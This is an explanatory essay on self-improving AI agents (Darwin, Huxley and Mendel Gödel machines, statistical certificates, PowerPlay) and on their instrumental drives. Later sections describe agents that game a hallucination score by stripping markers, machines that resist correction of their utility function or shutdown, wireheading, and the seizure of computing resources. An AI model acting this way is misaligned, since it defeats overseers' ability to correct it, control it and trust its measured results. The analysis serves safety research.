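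### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Benchmarks make the comparison between old and new versions fairer, because both can attempt the same tasks. Yin and colleagues published Gödel Agent in 2025. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it as the first system inspired by the Gödel machine in which a language model rewrites the agent it belongs to. The same agent solves the tasks and edits its own code, but an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at editing itself.

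Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, address this by using programming tasks. An agent's code is a program, so they assume that an agent that programs better will also edit itself better. Their system starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chances rise roughly in proportion to its score and fall with the number of working children it already has, but they never reach zero.
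2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds this feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. In the main experiment, an agent that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two went on to another 140.
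5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

The new agent doesn't have to score higher than its parent to be kept. A low score only makes it less likely to become a parent itself. This proved useful because two ancestors of the best agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. Requiring every new agent to improve on its parent would have eliminated them.

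The first agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same, so the gain came from the code around it. For example, the agents learned to view selected lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

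On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent did about equally well on both sets, so the small set wasn't easier for it. The later gap probably arose because the search picked the best of many agents on those 50 tasks, which favors agents that were lucky or happened to suit those tasks.

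Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so the agent doing the editing never improved. Progress was good at first but soon tapered off. The other had no archive and always built on the latest working agent, so one bad change made later progress harder. The full system beat both on both benchmarks.

Many of the improvements also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. The improvements transferred unevenly between benchmarks. The best agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the best agent developed on Polyglot, but that agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

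The agents could edit only their own code, whereas a Gödel machine may rewrite all of its software. The language model, the archive and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave changing them, including retraining the model, to future work.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin machine rates a possible parent by its own score, but a parent is only useful if it leads to good descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine of Wang, Piękos and colleagues therefore pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, which biologists call a clade. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, give the rule. If the members of a clade have solved $n_s$ tasks and failed $n_f$, the machine draws a random number from the distribution

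$$\text{Beta}\big(\kappa(1+n_s),\ \kappa(1+n_f)\big)$$

and picks the agent with the highest draw as the next parent. The draws lie between 0 and 1 and average $(1+n_s)/(2+n_s+n_f)$. A larger $\kappa$ makes them scatter less. They also scatter less as results accumulate, so an agent with few results still has a chance of a high draw.

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks, and its descendants solve 90 of 240. Agent B solves 24 of 60, and its descendants solve 156 of 240. The Darwin machine would favor A if both had the same number of children. The Huxley machine would favor B, because B's clade has solved 180 of 300 tasks and A's has solved 120.

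The machine also decides when to create an agent and when to test existing ones. It creates a new agent only if $N^{\alpha}$ is at least the current number of agents, where $N$ is the number of tests so far. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a machine that has 20 agents must have run at least 400 tests in total before it can create another.

According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a machine that knew the true long-term productivity of every clade could simulate a Gödel machine. The real machine has to estimate that productivity from existing descendants, which may be a poor guide to future ones. The estimate also averages their results, so one excellent descendant among many poor ones hardly raises it.

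*Hyperagents* (2026) removes a different restriction. The Darwin machine relies on agents getting better at editing themselves as they get better at coding, but an agent that graded essays wouldn't learn to program from its task. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent and a meta agent, which writes new versions of the whole program, including the meta agent. An essay grader built this way could improve its method for producing better essay graders.

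This brings the design closer to the Gödel machine, whose proof searcher can rewrite itself. But a better meta agent doesn't change how well the current task agent performs. Its value appears only in later versions, so a test of the current version can't detect it.

### The newest scores

Liu and colleagues' Mendel Gödel Machine builds on the Huxley machine but changes the evidence an agent sees when it edits itself. In earlier systems, the agent usually sees one failed attempt. Here it can also see two of its own attempts at different tasks, which may reveal a recurring weakness, or its attempt at a task alongside the attempt of an agent from another lineage.

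The table combines scores from three papers: Zhang, Hu and colleagues; Liu and colleagues; and *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* by Darzi, Balija and He (2026). It includes the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) of Robeyns and colleagues, in which the best agent so far makes the next change. A dash means that none of the three papers gives a starting score in its main results.

| System | Language model | Tasks | Start | Best |
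|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | not listed | random subset of SWE-bench Verified | 17% | 53% |
| Darwin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | subset of SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Huxley | different from Darwin's | 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | – | 56.7% |
| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | – | 78.3% |
| Darwin | o3-mini | full Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.3% |
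| Mendel, transferred | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Polyglot | – | 96.9% |

The models and subsets differ, so these scores don't show which method is best. On Polyglot, the Mendel machine started 20 points above where the Darwin machine finished, so much of the difference between their final scores comes from the model. The agents developed their code with Qwen, and the 96.9% came from giving that code to another model.

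Darzi and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. They used one set of tasks to choose agents and another to score the final choice, with twelve runs per setting. Huxley selection raised scores on the second set by 3.7 to 6.6 points across two models and two benchmarks. These gains are much smaller than those in the table, but the agents were much simpler. Each consisted of a prompt and a loop that wrote a solution, tested it and retried once, so there may have been less to improve.

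Their own method predicts how good a change will be from the text of the edit and the parent's score, before anyone runs the new agent. A Gödel machine also judges changes in advance, but it uses proofs. The method's predictions were weak, with a rank correlation with the measured results of between 0.18 and 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, the method reached 87.0% and Huxley selection 85.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.87 to 4.70 points, so the difference may have been due to chance.

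### How much evidence a certificate needs

None of these selection rules limits the risk of mistaking a lucky result for a real improvement. A statistical test can limit that risk for one change, but small risks add up over many changes. The same happens when PowerPlay allows a small chance of forgetting in each round.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a certificate that limits the total risk of adopting a change that isn't an improvement. The designer sets an error budget $\delta$, for example 0.05. Before testing change number $k$, the machine reserves a part of the budget, $\alpha_k$, and the parts may never add up to more than $\delta$. It freezes the new version, runs it and the current one on fresh random tasks, and adopts the new version only if the evidence is strong enough that a change that isn't an improvement would pass with probability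 at most $\alpha_k$. The probability of ever adopting such a change is then at most $\delta$, because it can't exceed the sum of the separate risks.

One suitable test uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of random numbers is likely to stray from its true value. If both versions get a score between 0 and 1 on each task, the gain on a task lies between −1 and 1. After $n$ tasks, the machine adopts the change if the average gain $\bar{X}_n$ satisfies

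$$\bar{X}_n > \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha_k)}{n}}, \quad \text{which means} \quad n > \frac{2\ln(1/\alpha_k)}{\bar{X}_n^2}$$

For example, a budget of 0.05 can be split into parts $\alpha_k = 0.05 \cdot 6/(\pi^2 k^2)$, which add up to exactly 0.05 over infinitely many attempts. Wu and colleagues used this schedule in their original design and now treat it as one option among several. The table shows how many evaluations are needed to certify an observed gain of 0.05, or five percentage points. The observed gain may be lower than the true gain, so the last column shows how many evaluations are enough for a 90% chance of passing if the true gain is 0.05.

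| Attempt | $\alpha_k$ | Observed gain of 0.05 | True gain of 0.05, 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0304 | 2,800 | 9,200 |
| 10 | 0.000304 | 6,500 | 15,200 |
| 100 | 0.00000304 | 10,200 | 20,700 |

Rejected changes count as attempts, so the tenth attempt may come before the machine has adopted anything. The machine must also run both versions in each evaluation. The Darwin machine tested its agents on at most 200 tasks. With 200 evaluations, this test would require an observed gain of about 19 points on the first attempt and 28 on the tenth, and few single changes improve an agent that much.

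Other tests can need less evidence. Wu and colleagues describe one that works like a series of bets. The machine starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets a fixed fraction of it on the new version at each task. If it bets half, its money grows by 50% when only the new version succeeds, halves when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. If the change is useless, the chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha_k$ units is at most $\alpha_k$. For $\alpha_k = 0.025$ the machine needs 40 units, which it could reach by winning ten bets and losing none. It can check its total after every task and stop as soon as it has enough.

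Wu and colleagues tried the complete procedure on an image classifier. Each possible change was further training at one of three learning rates, which control the size of each adjustment to the network. Each attempt used 25,000 evaluations. The first candidate gained 11.9 points and passed. The second looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain in the test, so the classifier stayed as it was. The evaluations took about half a minute per attempt because classifying an image is quick. A coding agent may need several minutes for each task, so the same amount of evidence would take far longer to collect.

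The experiments also show that a strict budget isn't always worthwhile. In one simulation, a program chose among settings for a numerical calculation. When it adopted every change that looked good in a quick check of eight tasks, it made at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. With the full certificate, this never happened in 2,000 runs, but the program used about nine times as many evaluations. A 5% test for each change, without a total budget, also made no mistakes and used slightly fewer evaluations than the full certificate. In other simulations, the total budget prevented some mistakes, but nearly all of these were changes with no effect, and the final results were worse because the machine also rejected more good changes.

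Wu and colleagues also prove that if there is a fixed limit to how strong the evidence from any attempt can be, the expected number of adopted changes is finite. As the table shows, with 6,500 evaluations per attempt, an observed gain of 0.05 is enough for adoption on the tenth attempt but not on the eleventh. To keep improving forever by changes of this size, the machine must collect more and more evidence.

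### Accepting a limited share of mistakes

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a method that allows some mistakes but limits the expected share of adopted changes that make the agent worse by at least some tolerance $\varepsilon$. Each adopted change lets the agent use a less strict threshold for later ones, and a language model assigns more of the error budget to changes that look promising. The guarantee holds even if the language model judges the changes badly.

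The experiments compared TRUST with other rules on three benchmarks and two language models. Each run had 30 rounds, with 200 examples for deciding on changes and 300 for measuring the results. A greedy rule adopted every change with a higher score, and on average 45.6% of the changes it adopted brought no improvement. For TRUST the figure was 2.8%. One version of the Statistical Gödel Machine adopted no changes and another adopted three across all its runs, as one would expect with only 200 examples.

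TRUST gained 24.8 points on average, and the greedy rule gained 23.6. The greedy rule did better than TRUST in two of the six settings, although its performance fluctuated more along the way. Adopting many bad changes therefore did surprisingly little damage to the final result, presumably because the good changes outweighed them.

The formal guarantee also allows much larger losses than the experiments showed. Gao and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.10 and the allowed share to 30%, so a change that lowers the agent's score by nine points doesn't count as a mistake. Five such changes in a row could lower it by 45 points without violating the guarantee. Wu and colleagues point to earlier research on medical prediction software that studied this kind of gradual decline, called "bio-creep". In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the agent never lost more than a fraction of a point on average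 in any setting.

The guarantee also depends on an assumption about reused examples. The agent sees feedback from earlier rounds, so later changes may suit those examples and look better than they are. TRUST corrects for this with a number that the designer must choose, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right value from data.

### Performance on tasks outside the test

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies when a machine that changes itself can still apply what it learns to new examples. In the paper's model, the agent changes itself only if it has a formal proof that the change will immediately raise its utility. But the utility depends on a finite set of evidence, so even a valid proof doesn't show that the agent will do well on examples outside that set.

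Whether success on a set of examples is evidence of success on new ones depends on the agent's capacity, measured by the VC dimension. This is the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a square, as in PowerPlay's first experiment, have a VC dimension of 3. For points on a line, rules that use a polynomial of degree $d$ have a VC dimension of $d+1$. Polynomials of degree 19 can therefore match any labels on 20 examples, even random ones, so a perfect score on those examples is no evidence that the rule will work on others.

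Suppose an agent fits a polynomial to its examples and raises the degree by one whenever this improves the fit. Each step looks justified, but the agent may end up memorizing its examples. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that a self-modifying agent keeps a guarantee of learning for every distribution of examples if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the rules it could ever reach, taken together. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because many simple families of rules can have a high capacity when combined.

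One proposed rule has two gates. A change must keep the agent within a family of limited capacity that the designer fixed beforehand, and it must reduce the error on separate validation examples by more than $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$, where $\varepsilon_V$ allows for chance and $\tau$ is the minimum real improvement. If $\varepsilon_V$ is 0.02 and $\tau$ is 0.01, the measured error has to fall by more than five percentage points. With high probability, every change that passes both gates reduces the true error by at least one point.

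This also limits the number of changes. If the agent starts with an error of 40% and the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, it can adopt at most 30 changes. An agent with a fixed kind of task will eventually run out of improvements, so an open-ended process needs new tasks. PowerPlay invents them, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that future versions of the Darwin machine could develop the tasks along with the agents.

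The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, and large neural networks often generalize much better than such guarantees suggest, so it doesn't show that existing coding agents will fail on new tasks. The two gates are also hard to apply to coding agents, because nobody has a practical way to calculate the joint capacity of a language model, its tools and its memory. It is easier to test the final agent on tasks not used in the search, as Darzi and colleagues did, though this only covers tasks of the kind tested.

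### Later effects and the meaning of the score

A test of the current version can also miss a change's effects on later versions. Suppose an agent deletes a slow logging routine and solves more tasks in the time available. Its score rises, but its descendants no longer have the logs they need to decide what to improve. A Gödel machine's target theorem would have to include that loss, but a certificate for the score wouldn't. Wu and colleagues state that their certificate doesn't compare the machine's whole future with and without the change. The Darwin machine has some protection because older agents stay in its archive, and the Huxley machine would eventually detect the clade's poor results.

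The designer also has to protect the test from the machine so that the results stay meaningful. Wu and colleagues don't allow changes to the scoring program, the test data or the record of the error budget. Wang, Dorchen and Jin require the same protection for their two gates, since an agent that could edit the gates might gain utility by weakening them. If the machine may change a gate, something else has to check that change, and Wang, Dorchen and Jin don't claim to have solved this problem. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine avoids a separate checker at each level, but only if it can prove things about its own later proofs.

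Even a protected test may not measure what the designer wants. In a side experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the Darwin machine to reduce a form of hallucination in which an agent falsely claims to have used a tool. The scoring program detected these claims using special markers in the agent's output. Some agents removed the markers, which raised the score without solving the problem. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behavior in the main experiments, but they warn that a benchmark that leaves out safety could make an agent less safe with each generation.

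Proofs don't solve this problem either. A designer also writes a Gödel machine's utility function, and the proof shows only that a rewrite raises that utility. If the designer had used the same flawed score as the utility function, removing the markers would have raised the utility, and the machine might have been able to prove it.

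## Self-improvement as the goal and as a means

The utility function also determines how far a Gödel machine will improve itself. Self-improvement is an instrumental goal for this machine, one it pursues only because it helps with something else, whereas in PowerPlay it is the final goal, pursued for its own sake.

PowerPlay's loop has no end point, however many tasks it learns to solve. Self-improvement is its goal only in a loose sense, because it tests only whether a change adds a task now and never compares possible futures. Its rule therefore gives it no reason to resist being switched off. A Gödel machine does compare possible futures, so it may have reasons to keep itself running, gather resources or stop improving.

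The Gödel machine stops improving itself in the lever world, where it deletes its proof searcher because pressing the lever yields the most reward. Schmidhuber calls such environments "uninteresting". In many other cases, he expects the machine to keep searching for proofs and only speed up parts of the searcher or change the order in which it generates proofs. His expectation seems right wherever the machine can't prove that it already gets the maximum reward.

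### Building hardware for most of a lifetime

Schmidhuber describes a machine that spends 10 of its 100 years building faster computers with materials it has to take from its surroundings. Its utility function has no term for hardware, but the computers let it collect more reward in the remaining 90 years.

The same reasoning can justify a second project, and a third. Suppose the machine earns one unit a year at first, each 10-year project doubles its yearly reward, and it earns nothing while it builds:

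| Projects | Years left to earn | Units per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 2 | 180 |
| 4 | 60 | 16 | 960 |
| 7 | 30 | 128 | 3,840 |
| 8 | 20 | 256 | 5,120 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 | 5,120 |
| 10 | 0 | 1,024 | 0 |

The machine does best if it builds for 80 or 90 of its 100 years. This might surprise a designer who asked only for a high total reward. The formula doesn't stop the machine from using materials that people need, unless doing so lowers its reward.

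The machine stops building because its lifetime is finite. If it could run forever and valued all years equally, one more project would always look worthwhile, and it might never collect its reward, like the agent that never presses the button. Discounting later reward can prevent this. If each decade counts for less than half as much as the one before, even the first project is a loss.

More computing power also has to bring more reward. In the lever world it doesn't, because no program can earn more than one unit per step. And the machine has to prove the gain, which requires axioms about how the physical world responds to attempts to build computers.

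### Omohundro's drives

*The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to behave in this way. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them to appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. The published version (Omohundro, 2008) opens with a chess-playing robot. He argues that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

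His drives include self-improvement, self-protection, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. He also expects almost all systems to protect their utility functions from modification and the systems that measure utility from corruption. A related paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), adds creativity. The two designs compare with his list as follows:

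| Drive | Gödel machine | PowerPlay |
|---|---|---|
| Improve itself | follows from the utility function if the gain is provable | built in |
| Use resources efficiently | follows, since slow computation costs reward | built in, since doing an old task faster counts as a new task |
| Be creative | follows only where new ideas bring reward | built in, as the invention of tasks |
| Acquire resources | follows where they bring more reward | not built in, but can arise as a skill |
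| Protect itself | follows where a longer life brings more reward | absent |
| Protect its utility function | follows in most cases | has no utility function |
| Keep the measurement of utility accurate | absent if utility is a sum of reward inputs | absent |

Schmidhuber describes a longer expected lifetime for the robot that has to find gasoline as a by-product of maximizing expected reward. He wrote this before Omohundro's papers appeared.

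PowerPlay has no such by-product. Schmidhuber warns that unchecked curiosity can be harmful or even fatal to the learning system. For example, a robot could invent the task of reaching the bottom of a cliff and solve it by jumping. PowerPlay's check on old skills might not prevent this, because replaying stored inputs doesn't show whether the robot still has a working arm.

PowerPlay is also a partial exception to Omohundro's claim about systems "of any design". His argument starts from systems that seek goals, but PowerPlay's loop doesn't choose changes for their later consequences. A solver inside the loop could still seek goals while it works on a task. If the task takes a robot 10,000 steps and somebody might switch it off at step 5,000, a solver that prevents the shutdown may pass a test that another solver fails.

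### Who approves a new utility function?

A Gödel machine may change its utility function only if the change is provably better under the present one. According to Schmidhuber, this rules out a switch to a "bogus" utility function that offers huge rewards in the near future. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) likewise concludes that an agent that modifies itself only if this strictly increases its expected utility will not change its utility function or how much it discounts later rewards.

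Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examined when this protection works and when it fails. They use the Gödel machine as an example of an agent that can change its own policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. In their model, each action $a$ does something in the world and also selects the policy or utility function for the next step. A "realistic" agent calculates the value of an action as

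$$Q(h,a) = E\left[u_t(h') + \gamma V^{\pi'}(h')\right]$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, and $h'$ is the history after the action and the world's response. The current utility function is $u_t$, and $\pi'$ is the policy the agent will follow after the action. The value of continuing with that policy, still measured by $u_t$, is $V^{\pi'}$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later utility less weight.

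Two small changes to this formula produce agents that behave badly. An "ignorant" agent assumes it will keep its current policy however it modifies itself. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Suppose good play earns an average of 0.6 per step, arbitrary moves earn 0.1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. An average of 0.6 per step is then worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9), or 6 units in total. Counted from the step after the change, the agents would calculate these values:

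| Agent | Keep the utility function | Replace it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | replace |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | keep |

The hedonistic agent judges a change to its utility function by the new function, which will return 1 at every step. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well after the change, so it sees no difference and might make the change by accident. The realistic agent predicts that the change would make it stop caring about its moves, and it judges that result by its current utility function.

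Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function, in all the situations the agent actually reaches. The proof goes step by step. If the current policy is optimal, choosing a successor that would act worse after some possible observation would lower the expected utility, because every observation in the model has a positive probability. An optimal policy therefore never chooses such a successor. The agent may still rewrite itself in ways that don't make it act worse, for instance to compute faster.

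The Gödel machine resembles the realistic agent because its target theorem uses the current utility function and covers what the rewritten software will do. But the theorem about realistic agents doesn't fully apply to the Gödel machine, because it assumes that the agent acts optimally from the start and knows the effect of every modification. A Gödel machine may start with a poor solver and knows only the effects it can prove. If its axioms omit a side effect of a rewrite, the machine can damage itself just as an ignorant agent would.

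A machine that judges changes by its present utility function can also have reason to replace that function, and Omohundro mentions exceptional systems that would modify theirs. Suppose a rival can read the machine's code and threatens to destroy 1,000 units of its reward unless it hands over 100. The rival would give up if the machine adopted a utility function under which giving in is always worse than refusing. This saves 100 units by the old utility function, so the machine has a reason to make the change. It would then refuse later threats even when giving in would have served its original goal.

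Goal preservation is also a problem when the original goal is wrong. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its utility function. If the designers intended the function to improve as the agent learns, the agent has an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. A Gödel machine may also resist a planned correction if it can prove that the correction would reduce its utility as currently defined.

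### When the machine can influence its reward

None of this protects the reward signal. A Gödel machine's software can't write to its reward input, but its actions can change what arrives there.

Suppose a robot gets one unit of utility whenever a scanner at a warehouse door detects a crate, and carrying a crate through the door takes 100 steps. Over a million steps, carrying crates earns 10,000 units. If the robot finds that it can trigger the scanner once per step by waving a label in front of it, it can earn 1,000,000. Waving the label scores higher under the robot's existing utility function, with no change to that function. A Gödel machine that could prove the gain would rewrite its solver to wave the label.

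Everitt and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't cover wireheading, which they treat separately from self-modification. Their chess agent will not replace its utility function, but it might alter the chess program so that it receives a high reward without winning. They cite Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who modeled wireheading in 2011. Wang, Dorchen and Jin list reward hacking and self-termination among the failures that Orseau and Ring described for self-modifying agents that year.

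Schmidhuber describes the best strategy in the lever world as repeating a "pleasure center-activating action". Waving the label is also such an action, so the lever world now looks less unusual. Any environment can become "uninteresting" in his sense once the machine finds an easy way to trigger its own reward.

The machine might then delete its proof searcher, but only if nothing threatens its reward. If a technician is likely to repair the scanner, the machine gains more by keeping its abilities and stopping the technician. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar danger for hedonistic agents, which may come to care only about surviving to enjoy their deluded rewards. They add that a deluded agent might not care whether it is shut down, and leave open which outcome to expect.

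The designer can avoid rewarding the scanner's signal. Schmidhuber's general utility function, $u(s, Env)$, can depend directly on the state of the world, such as the number of crates in the warehouse. Everitt and colleagues note that a utility function can also take the agent's actions into account, which can prevent the agent from manipulating the reward signal. For example, the function could give no credit for a signal that comes after the agent waves the label.

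Both remedies require more from the designer. A formula for crates in the warehouse needs a formal definition of a crate. Because the machine still learns about the crates only through its sensors, it also needs axioms that connect sensor readings with real crates. If these axioms wrongly imply that the scanner is always reliable, the machine can prove that waving a label at the scanner fills the warehouse.

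PowerPlay has no running total of reward to inflate. If its solver learns to fool a camera, it has gained another skill, and if PowerPlay invented the task itself, nobody intended a different result. But if a user set the task, the solver may pass the check without doing what the user meant, as some coding agents did on benchmarks.

### Schmidhuber's warning about PowerPlay

Schmidhuber ends his PowerPlay paper with "words of caution". He advises against letting a general version loose in an uncontrolled situation, such as a network of computers on the internet, especially if it can control physical devices or acquire more computing power and physical resources. Unlike a traditional computer virus, such a system would keep changing in ways that are hard to predict. He compares its drive to that of people who seek more power once their basic needs are met, and says that this drive may sometimes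 conflict with human intentions.

Because a task can include a time limit, a system like PowerPlay could acquire resources without planning to. Suppose the old solver needs eight seconds by a physical clock for a calculation, and PowerPlay proposes doing the same calculation within two seconds. A changed solver that spreads the work over ten processors instead of one may finish in one second. If it can still do all the old tasks, PowerPlay accepts it. Taking over nine more processors then counts as progress, just as finding a better algorithm would.

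PowerPlay would not begin a 10-year construction project just to use the resulting hardware later. It accepts whatever passes the test with the least search, so it might seize a poorly protected computer nearby and never build a factory. But it can do this in every round, and each acquisition can make more tasks solvable.

A designer can discourage this by including hardware use in the cost function. Schmidhuber mentions energy as a possible cost alongside time and storage. The new solver loses its advantage if running ten processors for one second has a higher cost than running one processor for eight seconds. The example cost function for Variant II includes only the solver's length and running time, so extra processors don't increase the cost unless the designer adds a term for them.

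### Which limits would survive a stronger search?

Several things limit both drives in practice, but some of these limits hold only because the search is weak. One can test them by imagining a search a million times faster. Universal search could then reach programs about 20 bits longer in the same time, and the proof technique that takes 40,000 years to find would take about two weeks.

PowerPlay's task space passes this test. In the photograph experiment, every task was to halt in some internal state after looking at the picture. A faster search would have found more of these tasks, but none that involved the internet. The set of possible solvers also passes, since a network with a fixed number of connections can take only a limited number of forms. Schmidhuber says that PowerPlay's behavior depends on the tasks, the solvers, the candidate programs and the search algorithm. If all four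 are fully general, few limits remain besides those of computability.

Storage constrains PowerPlay only if the system can't get more of it. On an isolated computer, the designer sets this limit by choosing the hardware. On a network, a candidate program might get more storage by renting or taking over another machine.

The computation that search requires limits PowerPlay mostly by accident. Nobody designed the retests to keep it harmless, and any improvement in search weakens the limit they provide. Replacing blind search with a language model could weaken it far more than faster hardware would. Users can steer PowerPlay by inserting useful tasks, but however many they insert, it will go on to invent more of its own.

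A fixed lifetime and a known maximum reward limit the Gödel machine's growth even if its search becomes faster. A goal that favors restraint also limits growth. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible and one that aims to be as unintelligent as possible. A designer who needs difficult work done will rarely want such goals.

The difficulty of finding proofs, by contrast, currently prevents nearly every self-rewrite, including the dangerous ones, but a strong enough prover would remove that difficulty.

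Axioms fall between these cases. A designer could leave out all facts about building computers, so that the machine can't prove a hardware project would be worthwhile. But the machine can record its observations as theorems, and if the axioms allow a wide range of possible worlds, it may work out the missing facts. Leaving out more axioms makes those facts harder to work out but also blocks useful improvements.

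Wang, Dorchen and Jin argue that self-modification needs structural limits as well as a good objective. They distinguish changes to five parts of an agent: its learning rule, the range of rules it can represent, its architecture, the machine it runs on, and the component that approves changes. Changing the learning rule may leave the agent's capacity unchanged, while adding memory or new features can increase it without limit. They limit capacity to protect the agent's ability to learn, not to keep it from taking resources. But a designer could use the same approach to limit the processors and storage the system may ever access, even if more would serve its objective.

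### Reading the goal and ending the process

One argument for making self-improvement the explicit goal is that the system's drives are easier to see. Anyone who reads PowerPlay's acceptance test can see that the system will always look for more abilities. In the version based on OOPS, an engineer can also review the whole development in the system's read-only record. The designer can exclude a kind of task in advance or end the loop after 1,000 rounds. A Gödel machine's drives are harder to find. For example, a utility function that rewards a short route through a network of points doesn't mention computers, yet it might lead the machine to spend most of its time building them.

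PowerPlay's rule accepts any task that passes its test, so reading the rule reveals little about what the system will learn. The stored record shows what the system has learned, but only afterward. If the task space is broad, the designer would have to anticipate every harmful skill to exclude it.

A system with an explicit drive to improve also always has a reason to keep improving. If a Gödel machine earns a single reward for settling a mathematical conjecture, it has nothing left to gain once the conjecture is settled. PowerPlay would store the proof and look for another task. It would also try to produce the same proof faster, whether or not anyone needed the speedup.

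The Gödel machine does have that advantage, but it depends on the utility function. With a lifetime of 100 years and doubling rewards, the machine in the table stopped building only after 80 years. PowerPlay has no natural end, but it also has no reason to prevent one, so an engineer can limit the number of rounds without having to overcome a plan to avoid the limit. This holds only as long as the solver has not learned to interfere with the loop as part of some task.

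A designer could also combine the two designs by giving a Gödel machine Schmidhuber's curiosity reward as its utility function. Learning would then be the machine's final goal, as in PowerPlay, but the machine would also plan ahead. It could prove that more hardware and more running time would let it learn more, and that being switched off would stop it from learning.
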